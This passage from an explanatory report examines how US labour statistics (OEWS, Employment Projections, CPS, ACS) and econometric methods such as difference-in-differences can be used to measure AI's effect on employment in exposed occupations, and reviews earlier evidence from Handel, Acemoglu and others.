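3. For every other establishment, BLS finds about ten similar ones that did respond, called donors, and takes a weighted average of their staffing patterns.

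BLS gives more weight to donors that match more closely. It multiplies five scores, for size, response date, industry, ownership and area, and a perfect match on any of them scores 1. A donor in a different detailed industry scores 0.25 for industry. The date score is 1 − p/6, where p is the number of panels since the donor responded, so a current response scores 1 and one from five panels ago scores 1/6.

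Dey, Piccone and Miller (2019), in *Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program*, work through the case of a Pennsylvania business with 100 employees and five donors. The donors' relative weights are 0.275, 0.229, 0.214, 0.173 and 0.109, and one occupation makes up 18.8%, 31.1%, 0%, 33.7% and 38.5% of their staff. The estimate for the business is

0.275 × 18.8 + 0.229 × 31.1 + 0.214 × 0 + 0.173 × 33.7 + 0.109 × 38.5 ≈ 22.3 jobs.

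Most of the count relies on staffing patterns borrowed from other businesses, called donors. When Dey and colleagues applied MB3 to May 2016, donors supplied the staffing patterns for about 95 million of the 137 million jobs outside federal and state government. Nearly all the donors were in the same state and the same fairly narrow industry as the businesses they were matched to.

But none of the five scores measures the use of technology. If an insurance office replaces its claims clerks with software and doesn't respond to the survey, MB3 will still estimate that it employs clerks if similar offices that do respond employ them. Such errors should roughly cancel out over a large random sample, but not if businesses that adopt AI early are less likely than others to respond.

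The change of method made a large difference to the estimates for some occupations. Dey and colleagues compared the old and new estimates for the same month, using the same survey responses. For the 22 major occupational groups, nine-tenths of the differences fell between −2.7% and 1.2%. Across 818 detailed occupations, about 15% of the estimates differed by roughly 11% or more. A researcher who joins official figures from before and after May 2021 could mistake a difference of that size for a large fall or rise in employment. The risk is much smaller for broad groups of exposed occupations, because many of the differences offset one another.

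MB3 does shorten the delay, because it favours recent donors. In the 2016 trial, the six panels accounted for 29%, 23%, 19%, 13%, 10% and 7% of employment, from newest to oldest, instead of about a sixth each. With those shares, the example of the occupation that drops from 10% to 4% looks like this:

| Time since the drop | True share | Old method | MB3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (two new panels) | 4% | 8% | 6.9% |
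| Two years (four new panels) | 4% | 6% | 5.0% |
| Three years (six new panels) | 4% | 4% | 4% |

After a year, the MB3 estimates show about half of the drop, compared with a third under the old method, but the full drop still takes three years to appear. This lag is especially likely to mislead anyone trying to date an effect of ChatGPT. If the whole drop took place in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the MB3 estimates would show the occupation losing about 31,000 jobs by May 2023, another 19,000 by May 2024 and another 10,000 by May 2025, so all of the losses would appear to come after the release.

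The improvement is also an average, and some occupations will benefit less. BLS penalizes old answers from donors, but it uses an establishment's own report in full even if it is two and a half years old. The very largest employers enter the survey once every three years. If such a company replaced half its customer service staff with salespeople, its old staffing pattern could remain in the estimates until it is surveyed again.

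BLS adopted MB3 for its accuracy and because it would suit a future time series, according to *Implementing New Estimation Methodology for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a memo by Salmon, the head of the programme. The agency's researchers had also recommended a new sample design, which BLS had not introduced. Dey and colleagues caution that without a new design, even MB3 estimates are not suitable for year-to-year comparisons.

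That advice is sound when comparing a single occupation from one May to the next. It matters less when comparing large groups of occupations over three years or more, provided the occupation codes and the method stay the same. No other US source has as much occupational detail.

### Employment Projections

The Employment Projections programme fills the largest gap in OEWS by adding the self-employed, farm workers and private household workers. Each year BLS publishes employment for a base year and a projection for ten years later. *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, covers 2025 to 2035. BLS put the base-year total for 2024 at 170.0 million jobs, whereas the OEWS figures for May 2025 imply about 154 million.

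For employees, the Employment Projections series depends on OEWS. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes each industry's total from its monthly payroll survey and divides it among occupations in the proportions that OEWS reports, according to the agency's *Employment Projections* methods page. Delays and breaks in OEWS staffing patterns therefore affect this series too. If an occupation shrinks in both series, the second decline adds little independent evidence.

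BLS takes its figures for the self-employed from a household survey that uses broader occupational codes. It splits these figures into detailed occupations using OEWS proportions, which assumes that freelancers in a broad category are spread across detailed occupations in the same way as employees. Data on freelance translators or illustrators are therefore less reliable than the detailed list of occupations suggests.

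Only the base-year figures describe past employment. For the projected year, BLS economists review articles, interviews and data to judge how each occupation's share of its industry's employment will change. Those judgements can include the expected effects of AI, so a projected fall is not evidence that AI has reduced employment.

### The monthly household survey

The household survey is the Current Population Survey (CPS), which also produces the unemployment rate. It is the only one of the four series with monthly figures. It counts people rather than jobs and includes the self-employed. It also records age and whether people without a job are looking for one, neither of which OEWS collects. Researchers can follow the same people from one month to the next. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) combines the CPS with BLS data on job openings to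 measure how often workers at different levels of AI exposure find jobs and change employers.

The drawback of the CPS is its small sample. It covers about 60,000 households a month, and not all of them respond. Suppose it reaches 50,000 people with jobs, out of about 160 million in the country. Each then represents 3,200 workers, and an occupation of 100,000 people has about 31 respondents. If a tenth of them are in their early twenties, the figure for young workers in that occupation depends on about three people. Researchers therefore pool many months or group many occupations, but pooling months loses some of the detail about timing that made the CPS attractive.

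Response rates for the household and employer surveys behind the monthly jobs figures have fallen steadily over the past decade, according to Legis1's summary of a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office.

The CPS uses Census Bureau occupation codes, which are fewer and broader than the SOC's. In January 2020 it switched all at once to a version that matches the 2018 SOC, whereas OEWS phased in its change over three years. The CPS switch came two months before the pandemic closed much of the economy, so a series that runs from 2019 to 2021 spans both events. This coding break does not affect comparisons between years after 2022, which is one reason to prefer the CPS for the period since ChatGPT's release.

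### The American Community Survey

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS) also asks households about their members' ages and occupations, but it has a far larger sample of 3.54 million addresses a year. The data files the Bureau releases for research cover about 1% of the population, so an occupation with 100,000 workers would have roughly 1,000 respondents instead of 31. This makes the ACS the better source for young workers in a particular occupation. But its standard estimates are annual, so they are of little use for dating a change to within a few months.

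A change in the 2024 figures complicates comparisons with earlier years. The Census Bureau weights responses to the American Community Survey (ACS) so that they add up to its official population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. For 2024 it raised those estimates to include more of the refugees, asylum seekers and other humanitarian migrants who had arrived since 2022. The total population in the ACS rose by 5.2 million between 2023 and 2024. According to the Census Bureau's *Guidance for Comparing the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates* (2025), 3.3 million of that was growth during the year, and the other 1.9 million was a correction to the 2023 level. The published 2023 ACS estimates do not include this correction.

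The correction raised some people's weights more than others. The Census Bureau ties the weights of householders and their partners to the number of homes, which rose much less than the population. Most of the adjustment therefore applied to other household members, such as adult children, relatives and lodgers. Many of them are young, so the estimated number of young workers in an occupation could rise between 2023 and 2024 partly because the weights changed.

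The Census Bureau's *Population Controls and Other Methodology for the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates* recommends comparing percentages instead of totals where possible. This helps but does not remove the problem. If the new weights add more people to construction and cleaning than to office work, the share of workers in offices will fall even if no office has cut a job. In a study of AI, that would look like a relative decline in exposed occupations.

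Non-response to the ACS is also a concern because it varies with income. Administrative records show incomes above $150,000 for 22.5% of all households sampled in 2024 and 24.6% of those that responded, a wider gap than in 2023. Well-paid occupations tend to score high on the newer exposure ratings, and the final population adjustment does not account for income. The ACS may therefore overcount some exposed occupations, by an amount that changes from year to year.

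| Series | What it counts | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS | Employees' jobs, yearly, in about 830 occupations | Size of detailed occupations by industry and area; changes over three years or more, with consistent codes and method | Sudden changes; workers' ages; unemployment; the self-employed |
| Employment Projections | Nearly all civilian jobs, yearly | Occupation totals that include the self-employed and farm workers | Trends among employees independent of OEWS; workers' ages |
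| CPS | People, monthly | Timing; age; unemployment; moves between jobs | Reliable figures for small occupations, especially by age |
| ACS | People, yearly | Age groups within fairly small occupations | Changes within a year; clean comparisons of totals between 2023 and 2024 |

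## How exposed and other occupations are compared

The simplest test is to use an exposure rating to split occupations into an exposed group and the rest, then compare how fast employment has grown in each. The difference in growth can change sign depending on the starting year, the weights or a single occupation.

### Growth, gap and shortfall

A group's growth is its employment at the end of the period divided by its employment at the start, minus 1. If g_exposed is the growth of the exposed occupations and g_other the growth of the rest, then

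gap = g_exposed − g_other

shortfall = 1 − (1 + g_exposed) / (1 + g_other).

The gap is measured in percentage points, and a negative gap means that employment in the exposed group fell relative to the others. The shortfall is the percentage by which the exposed group's employment is below what it would have been if it had grown as fast as the others. In the earlier example, exposed occupations grew by 2% and the others by 8%, so the gap is −6 points and the shortfall is 1 − 1.02/1.08, or 5.6%. The shortfall equals the 600,000 "missing jobs" divided by the 10.8 million jobs the group would have had.

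The two measures diverge over long periods. If employment grows 50% in exposed occupations and 80% in others, the gap is −30 percentage points, but the shortfall is only 16.7%, meaning exposed employment is that far below where it would be if it had grown 80% too. Two articles about the same data can therefore give very different impressions.

### How the base year changes the gap

One comparison is between accountants and auditors, who work mostly at desks, and electricians, who mostly do not. For May 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1,246,540 accountants and auditors and, in its *Data tables for the overview of May 2016 occupational employment and wages*, 607,120 electricians. Its figures for May 2019 were 1,280,700 and 688,620. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 1,449,500 and 757,220 for May 2025.

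| Starting point | Accountants' growth to May 2025 | Electricians' growth to May 2025 | Gap | Accountants' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 16.3% | 24.7% | −8.4 points | 6.8% |
| May 2019 | 13.2% | 10.0% | +3.2 points | −2.9% (ahead) |

From 2016 to 2025, accountants ended up about 105,000 jobs short of keeping pace with electricians. But measured from 2019, accountants did better than electricians. The difference comes from 2016 to 2019, when employment grew by 13.4% among electricians and 2.7% among accountants. A comparison of 2016 with 2025 therefore includes a gap that opened before ChatGPT existed.

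Moving the start date by one year can also change measured growth. BLS counted 1,318,550 accountants in May 2021 and 1,402,420 in May 2022, so growth to May 2025 is 9.9% if measured from 2021 and 3.4% if measured from 2022. The annual rates still differ, at 2.4% and 1.1%. The comparison group, too, can start from an unusual level. The number of heavy truck drivers fell from 1,856,130 in May 2019 to 1,797,710 in May 2020, so growth measured from 2020 includes their recovery from the pandemic.

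Sampling error is too small to explain swings of this size. BLS's standard errors for accountants are 0.6% of the estimate in 2016 and 0.5% in 2022, so the 12.5% growth in their employment between those years has a 90% margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The change of estimation method in May 2021 is a bigger concern. Both rows of the table compare years before and after it, and it could easily produce a gap of 3 points for a single occupation.

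### Six occupations, weighted and unweighted

The comparison now includes two more desk occupations, market research analysts and bookkeeping clerks, and two more manual ones, janitors and heavy truck drivers. This grouping by type of work is only illustrative. A real study would take its groups from a published rating, such as the BLS exposure categories, and name the rating.

The occupational codes are close enough to compare employment over time. Market research analysts have the code 13-1161 in both the 2010 and 2018 versions of the SOC, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). All six occupations also have their own titles in the May 2019 table, in which BLS merged some others. The definition of truck drivers mentioned tow truck drivers by May 2020 but not in 2016, so some of the growth in truck driver employment across that change could come from the wording.

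The job counts below are real, as are the growth rates for accountants, market research analysts and electricians. The other three growth rates are invented round numbers.

| Occupation | Group | Jobs in May 2019 | Growth to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | Exposed | 1,280,700 | 13.2% |
| Market research analysts | Exposed | 678,500 | 32.6% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Exposed | 1,512,660 | −10% (invented) |
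| Electricians | Other | 688,620 | 10.0% |
| Janitors | Other | 2,145,450 | 5% (invented) |
| Heavy truck drivers | Other | 1,856,130 | 10% (invented) |

One way to get a group's growth is to add up its jobs at each date, so that each occupation counts in proportion to its size. The exposed group then grows by 6.9% and the other by 7.7%, a gap of −0.8 points. The alternative is to average the growth rates and count each occupation once. That gives 11.9% and 8.3%, a gap of +3.6 points. The exposed occupations have fallen slightly behind or pulled ahead, depending on the weights. Leaving out market research analysts or bookkeeping clerks changes the gap even more, though leaving out accountants changes it less:

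| Occupations included | Gap, weighted by employment | Gap, each occupation counted once |
|---|---|---|
| All six | −0.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Without market research analysts | −7.1 points | −6.7 points |
| Without bookkeeping clerks | +12.2 points | +14.6 points |
| Without accountants | −4.5 points | +3.0 points |

Weighting occupations by employment better shows what happened to jobs as a whole, but a few very large occupations can then decide the result. An unweighted average, which counts each occupation once, is better for testing whether exposed occupations typically grow more slowly. However, tiny occupations then affect the result as much as huge ones. Employment of farm labour contractors, for example, rose 94%, from 160 in May 2019 to 310 in May 2025. Those 150 jobs would raise an unweighted average about seven times as much as the 168,800 jobs that accountants gained.

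Six hand-picked occupations would prove nothing about the whole economy, even if all the figures were real. OEWS covers about 830 occupations, and someone free to choose among them can get almost any answer. Results can differ widely even when the comparison occupations are in the same major group, as electricians, carpenters and first-line supervisors of construction and extraction workers are. Between May 2019 and May 2025, employment growth was 3.2 percentage points higher for accountants than for electricians. Carpenter employment fell by 8.7%, from 734,170 to 670,090, which puts accountants 21.9 points ahead of carpenters. Employment of the supervisors grew by 29.7%, which puts accountants 16.5 points behind them.

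Three occupations on each side also show very little about how much employment growth varies for reasons unrelated to AI. It is much safer to use every occupation the rating covers, and to choose the groups before looking at their employment.

### Difference-in-differences

With counts for many occupations over several years, economists usually fit a regression instead of comparing two totals. The standard one is called difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another:

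ln E(o,t) = a(o) + b(t) + β × exposed(o) × after(t) + error.

Here E(o,t) is employment in occupation o in year t. The regression uses its natural logarithm, ln, so that a 10% loss counts the same in a large occupation as in a small one. The variable exposed(o) is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, and after(t) is 1 in the years after the technology arrived and 0 before.

The term a(o) is an occupation fixed effect, a separate constant for each occupation. It removes permanent differences between occupations, such as the fact that there are more than twice as many bookkeeping clerks as market research analysts. The year fixed effect, b(t), removes anything that raises or lowers employment in all occupations by the same proportion in a given year. The coefficient β then measures the extra change in exposed occupations after the technology arrived.

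With two groups and two dates, researchers can work out the result by hand. For growth of 2% and 8%, β is ln(1.02) − ln(1.08), or −0.057, and 1 − e^β is 5.6%, the same as the shortfall. With more occupations and years, they can also add controls and calculate a standard error. Because an occupation's employment this year is usually close to last year's, ten annual counts are not ten independent observations. Researchers normally allow for this by "clustering" standard errors by occupation, which works poorly with only six occupations.

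To interpret β as the effect of AI, researchers must assume that exposed occupations would have grown at the same rate as the others without AI. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The two groups can differ in size, pay or anything else that stays constant, but the assumption fails if anything besides AI changes their relative growth. Year effects do not remove a shock that hits the groups differently. For example, when higher interest rates halt construction projects, electricians may lose work while accountants keep theirs.

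The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI, which is hard to ensure. Data centres need electricians, and if AI creates jobs for them, employment of accountants will fall relative to that of electricians even if no accountant loses work. AI could also reduce employment in both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged. For example, a firm that closes an office because of AI no longer needs janitors there. Difference-in-differences estimates how much more AI affected one group than the other, so it cannot give the total number of jobs AI created or removed.

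### Event studies

An event study replaces the single β with a separate one for each year except a base year. With 2022 as the base, the regression is

ln E(o,t) = a(o) + b(t) + sum over k of [β(k) × exposed(o) × year(t,k)] + error,

where k is every year in the data except 2022, and year(t,k) is 1 if t is the year k and 0 otherwise. Each β(k) measures how far ahead or behind the exposed occupations were in that year, compared with 2022. Plotted in order, the values trace the gap over time.

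Suppose, with invented numbers, that the values are +0.06 for 2016, +0.03 for 2019, 0 for 2022 and −0.03 for 2025. A difference-in-differences regression on the same data would compare 2025 with the average of the three earlier years, which is +0.03. It would give a β of −0.06, a relative decline of 5.8% that seems to follow ChatGPT's release. The event study shows that the relative decline was the same in each three-year period, before and after 2022.

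An event study still assumes parallel trends from the base year onwards. Values close to zero in all the years before 2022 make this assumption more believable but cannot prove it, because a new shock could separate the groups just as the technology arrives. If those earlier values have wide margins of error, a substantial trend could also go undetected. In OEWS data, even a sudden drop looks gradual because the survey pools its panels.

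Where the groups were already diverging, researchers sometimes subtract the earlier trend. This assumes that the trend would have continued, which may be no safer than assuming that the groups would have moved together. Between 2016 and 2019, employment of accountants fell 9.4% relative to that of electricians. At that pace it would have fallen another 18% by 2025, but it rose 2.9% instead. Subtracting the trend would therefore imply that events after 2019 raised accountants' employment by about 25%. It is far more likely that the 2016–19 decline was not a lasting trend.

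### Shares, scores and occupational groups

Researchers can study the number of jobs in an occupation or its share of all jobs. Total employment in OEWS grew by 5.9% between May 2019 and May 2025, so any occupation that grew more slowly lost share, even if it gained jobs. Accountants' share of all jobs rose from 0.87% to 0.93%.

Shares must add up to 100%, so when one occupation grows quickly, the share of the others falls. The number of home health and personal care aides rose from 3.2 million to 4.3 million over the same period. That alone would have reduced the share of office jobs, even if none had disappeared. In the logarithmic regressions above, however, the number of jobs and the share of jobs give the same β, because dividing every occupation by the same national total changes only the year effects.

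Many studies rank occupations by exposure score, divide them into quintiles, and compare the most exposed quintile with the least exposed. The results are easy to read, and the method works even if only the top group is affected. But it ignores differences within each quintile, and two occupations with nearly identical scores can fall into different quintiles. Researchers also have to decide whether each quintile should contain a fifth of the occupations or a fifth of the workers, which can give quite different groups.

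The alternative is to replace exposed(o) in the regression with the score itself. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is −0.10, an occupation scoring 0.3 grows about 1% less than one scoring 0.2, and the gap is the same between occupations scoring 0.8 and 0.7. This method uses all the information in the rating but assumes that equal increases in the score have equal effects. If AI replaces workers only once it can do nearly all of their tasks, the estimates will understate losses in the highest-scoring occupations and show losses in lower-scoring ones that never happened.

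Researchers can compare detailed occupations or the 22 major groups. Major groups have less sampling error, and many coding changes only move jobs within a group, which leaves its total unchanged. But major groups also combine very different work. Office and administrative support, with 19.5 million jobs in May 2019, included 159,930 data entry keyers as well as 339,650 mail carriers, who deliver mail by hand, which a language model cannot do.

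Coding changes do not always cancel out. Business and financial operations, the group that contains accountants and market research analysts, grew by 28.8% between May 2019 and May 2025. About 37% of the added jobs were for project management specialists and "all other" business operations specialists, whom BLS had combined in its 2019 hybrid codes. Their combined employment rose from 1.28 million to 2.15 million, but some of the increase may be people BLS previously counted under other codes. Without these two occupations, the group grew by 21.4%.

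## Employment in exposed occupations before ChatGPT

Between 2008 and 2018, the occupations that writers on automation most often described as threatened gained jobs as a group. Researchers who rated every occupation also found no clear link between AI exposure and employment growth before the pandemic. Most evidence of harm from those years comes from hiring at individual workplaces and from unemployment claims. Studies of industrial robots also found job losses, but in an earlier period.

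### The occupations that automation writers named

In the 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) study, Michael Handel collected the occupations that four widely cited works on automation used as examples. The works were *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, Frey and Osborne's paper, and a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey. Of these occupations, the 27 with BLS figures accounted for about a fifth of US jobs.

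Handel divided 27 occupations into two groups. In ten of them, including truck drivers and translators, any effect of technology would probably come from recent AI and robots. In the other 17, including cashiers and computer programmers, older kinds of computing were already changing the work.

| Employment growth | 1999–2009 | 2008–18 | 2008–18, as BLS had projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten occupations exposed mainly to new AI and robots | 10.4% | 13.9% | 8.7% |
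| 17 occupations already affected by older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| All US occupations | 10.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |

Employment did not fall in either group. The occupations exposed to new AI and robots grew twice as fast as US employment overall, contrary to what the writers led readers to expect. The older-computing occupations fell behind by 3.9 percentage points. But they had also fallen behind by 3.4 points in 1999–2009, before machine learning improved, so this relative decline seems to continue an older one.

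The 1999–2009 figures come from OEWS, while those for 2008–18 come from the Employment Projections programme, which also counts the self-employed. This makes little difference for most occupations, but Handel warns against comparing the two periods for maids and farmworkers. The published total for the older-computing group gives growth of 2.7%, but adding up the separate occupations gives 3.5%, which is still well below average.

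### Ten occupations exposed to new AI and robots

| Occupation | 1999–2009 | 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 193.3% | 49.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | 86.9% | 30.4% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 35.1% | 29.7% |
| Freight, stock and material movers | 4.9% | 27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5% | 8.9% |
| Janitors | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck operators | −3.8% | 0.8% |
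| Landscaping workers | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| Maids and housekeepers | −2.8% | −0.3% |
| Surgeons | −8.0% | −30.0% |

Fast food workers gained 957,000 jobs and freight and stock movers gained 637,000, accounting for 86% of the group's growth. The other eight occupations together grew by 3.4%, about half the national rate. The group's fast growth is therefore weak evidence that exposure to AI was harmless, though it contradicts specific predictions. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that could make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers expected fast food employment to fall by a quarter to a half by about 2030.

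The scale effect probably explains the growth in freight and stock moving. Employment in the occupation rose from 2.3 million to nearly 3 million as online shopping expanded, although warehouses were installing robots and BLS had projected a small fall. Demand may also explain the figures for translators, since globalisation gave businesses more to translate while machine translation was improving. Cheap automated financial advice may have served people who could never have afforded a human adviser, rather than replacing advisers.

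Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, so their effect on employment can be tested over an unusually long period. Vacuuming takes up a meaningful share of a maid's working time, yet the number of maids was almost the same in 2018 as in 2008. Surgeons are the only occupation in the group whose employment fell sharply, and Handel considers robots an unlikely cause. A systematic review had found no clear advantage for robotic surgery over conventional surgery, and the robotic operations cost more and took longer.

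In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The number of radiologists whose main activity was patient care rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association records, which Handel used because BLS does not count radiologists separately. Their share of all physicians who mainly cared for patients fell from 4.55% in 2010 to 4.26% in 2019, but much of that fall came before 2016.

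### Occupations already affected by older computing

| Occupation | 1999–2009 | 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Paralegals | 40.3% | 13.7% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Farmworkers and equipment operators | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Lawyers | 19.9% | 8.5% |
| Cashiers | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Retail salespersons | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Welders | −16.6% | −0.9% |
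| Counter and rental clerks | 6.2% | −2.7% |
| Loan officers | 49.0% | −3.5% |
| Retail supervisors | −6.0% | −8.1% |
| Tax preparers | 5.2% | −9.7% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −35.9% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −28.3% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −50.9% |
| Public relations specialists | 105.2% | No comparable figure |

Nine of the 16 occupations with figures for 2008–18 lost jobs over that period. Six of those nine had also lost jobs in 1999–2009, while the other three (loan officers, tax preparers, and counter and rental clerks) had grown. The public could already buy tax software when the number of tax preparers was rising, so its availability alone cannot explain the later fall.

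The steepest declines have causes that predate machine learning or have little to do with automation. BLS economists attribute the fall in telemarketing jobs mostly to "do not call" registers and caller ID. Journalists lost readers and advertising to the internet and social media, and websites took over much of ticket agents' work. BLS attributes the loss of programming jobs mainly to offshoring. Employment of software engineers, whose work overlaps with programmers', grew by about 456,000 over the same decade, more than twice the 176,000 jobs programmers lost. Some of that difference may reflect changes in job titles.

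Customer service representatives gained 720,000 jobs despite offshoring and automated phone menus, while total employment in the rest of the group fell. Customer service is also one of the occupations that people most often expect chatbots to replace, so its rapid growth before they arrived matters for later comparisons.

Handel also measured how unusual very steep declines are. Of the 669 occupations that OEWS data can follow consistently from 1999 to 2018, 15% shrank by at least a quarter per decade. They held only 9% of jobs in 1999. Total employment would have to shrink by about 27% per decade to fall by 47% in 20 years. The occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs over the 19 years lost 4.4 million between them, equal to 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. Typists, data entry keyers, telephone operators and sewing machine operators are among the largest losers, and older office technology,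 mechanisation and trade account for much of their decline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Frey and Osborne, because their 47% was not a forecast of job losses.

A list of examples also has limits as a test. Writers choose occupations that make their point vividly, and may pick some because they are already shrinking. The list leaves out four-fifths of jobs, and Handel had to judge which older technologies had affected each occupation. The dates are a bigger problem, because much of the progress in machine learning came between 2010 and 2015 and firms needed time to use it. If AI began to reduce employment in 2015, the 2008–18 figures would average three affected years with seven unaffected ones.

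### Studies of all occupations

Rating every occupation avoids hand-picking which ones to study. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2019) did this with an early version of their index in *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that, on average, the occupations AI affected most had a small rise in wages and no change in employment.

The relationship differed by income. Among higher-income occupations, Felten and colleagues found that greater AI impact was associated with higher growth in employment and wages. The wage gains came mainly in occupations that require more software skills. AI may have helped well-paid workers who could use it, but demand for such workers may have been growing anyway, and a correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

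The large falls in employment that Marlar reports from Webb's work were in occupations exposed to software and industrial robots, not AI. They suggest that task-based ratings can detect displacement where it has happened, which makes the absence of a similar pattern for AI more informative.

### Hiring at AI-exposed workplaces

Employment in an occupation can stay flat while some employers cut jobs and others add them. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, looked for this pattern in nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They calculated each workplace's exposure from the mix of occupations it advertised in 2010–12, using three ratings in turn: the Felten index, Webb's AI score and suitability for machine learning. They left out the information sector and professional and business services because firms in those sectors often sell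 AI rather than just use it.

Their model gives the conditions under which AI reduces hiring. For a workplace where AI takes over a small share of tasks, called its exposure, the proportional change in employment of non-AI workers is

[−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure.

ε is how strongly customers respond to price, ρ is the share of any cost saving that the firm passes on to customers, and π is the proportion by which AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over. The −1 is the displacement effect, and the rest is the productivity effect. Suppose AI takes over 10% of tasks and cuts their cost by 30%, the firm passes on the whole saving, and each 1% price cut raises sales by 3%. The bracket is then −1 + 2 × 0.3, or −0.4, and employment falls by 4%. With the same ε and ρ, AI would have to cut the cost of the tasks by at least 50% to avoid a fall in employment.

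Job advertisements for AI specialists rose quickly after 2010 and faster from about 2015, mostly at workplaces more exposed to AI. The table gives the results for other hiring and for employment by occupation. Each figure shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, roughly the difference between finance and mining on the Felten index. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

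| Rating | Non-AI vacancies at workplaces, 2010–18 | Same, comparing workplaces within a firm | Occupational employment growth, points a year, 2010–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten index | −13.8% (4.2) | −4.8% (1.4) | +0.51 (0.35) |
| Webb, AI score | −17.2% (3.7) | −2.2% (0.9) | −0.17 (0.29) |
| Suitability for machine learning | +7.0% (3.1) | +1.0% (1.2) | −0.37 (0.25) |

Workplaces that the Felten index rates as exposed cut their advertising for non-AI staff under every set of controls tested. The result with Webb's score is less stable and changes sign in one version. The rating of suitability for machine learning gives no consistent result, but it also predicted AI hiring least reliably of the three.

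The timing fits an effect of AI. Each standard deviation of exposure on the Felten index was associated with a 1.9% fall in vacancies from 2010 to 2014, too small to distinguish from zero, and an 11.9% fall from 2014 to 2018. Adding a control for exposure to ordinary software barely changed the estimate for the whole period.

The fall in employment is much less certain than the fall in vacancies. When Acemoglu and colleagues converted the fall in vacancies into employment, they estimated a 7.2% fall in non-AI workers, with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. They also compared workplaces by how well their tasks suited AI, regardless of whether the workplaces adopted it. Workplaces that hired more AI specialists tended to hire more of other workers too, perhaps because growing firms are quicker to invest in new technology.

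None of the three estimates for occupations is distinguishable from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI was still too small a part of the economy to show up in occupational totals. They roughly estimate that AI had reduced non-AI hiring by about 1% in both finance and manufacturing by taking over tasks. Workers one employer didn't hire may also have found the same kind of job elsewhere.

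But the test for occupations could have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate with Webb's score runs from about −0.7 to +0.4 points a year. At the lower end, employment in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed would have fallen nearly 6% behind after eight years. The employment figures also come from OEWS, whose pooled May 2018 estimates make it hard to distinguish the years when hiring fell at exposed workplaces.

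### The evidence on industrial robots

The best-known study to find job losses, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), compared areas instead of occupations. It measured how much each US commuting zone, a local labour market, depended on industries that were adopting industrial robots. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages fell in more exposed areas relative to less exposed ones. The paper estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points.

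Comparing areas captures knock-on effects that comparing occupations can miss. If a car plant lays off welders, local shops may also lose customers and cut staff, but an occupational comparison would count the shop assistants as unexposed. However, the period ends before the advances in machine learning, and most of the robots were factory machines doing fixed tasks. The result is good evidence that automation can reduce local employment, but it doesn't show how AI affects office employment.

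Evidence from other countries is less negative. Graetz and Michaels's *Robots at Work* (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

Welding was one of the first uses of industrial robots. In Handel's figures, the number of welders fell by 17% in 1999–2009, then by only 1% in 2008–18. This timing is compatible with robots having caused much of their job losses early, though factories were also losing work to foreign competition.

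### Unemployment claims

All these studies count jobs or vacancies, so they can miss people who lose their jobs while employers hire others with different skills. Suppose that over a few years an occupation goes from 95,000 people in work and 5,000 on unemployment benefits to 98,000 in work and 7,000 on benefits. Employment has risen by 3%, but the share on benefits has also risen, from 5% to 6.7%.

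Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, calculated this share, which they call unemployment risk, from state unemployment offices' records for 2010 to 2020:

unemployment risk = people on benefits / (people on benefits + people employed).

They calculated unemployment risk by month and state for each major occupational group, based on the last job each claimant had held. Changes in employment were a poor guide to unemployment risk. Across all groups and states, the correlation between an occupation's share of employment and its unemployment risk was only −0.13. In Nebraska, computer and mathematical occupations gained employment share while their unemployment risk rose.

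The researchers then tested how well twelve ratings predicted unemployment risk. The set includes most of the AI ratings as well as older measures of computer use and routine work.

| Information used | Share of variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's rating | 0.1% |
| The best single rating | 10.7% |
| All twelve ratings together | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, year, month and state | 57.4% |
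| All of these plus the twelve ratings | 75.5% |

The best single rating came from the OECD economists whose estimate was lower than Frey and Osborne's. Adding all the ratings to the other information explained a further 18.1 percentage points of the variation, and the improvement held on data the researchers had left out of the calculation. The ratings also improved predictions of states' total unemployment and of how many people left or lost jobs. Frank and colleagues take this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but acknowledge that they have not established cause.

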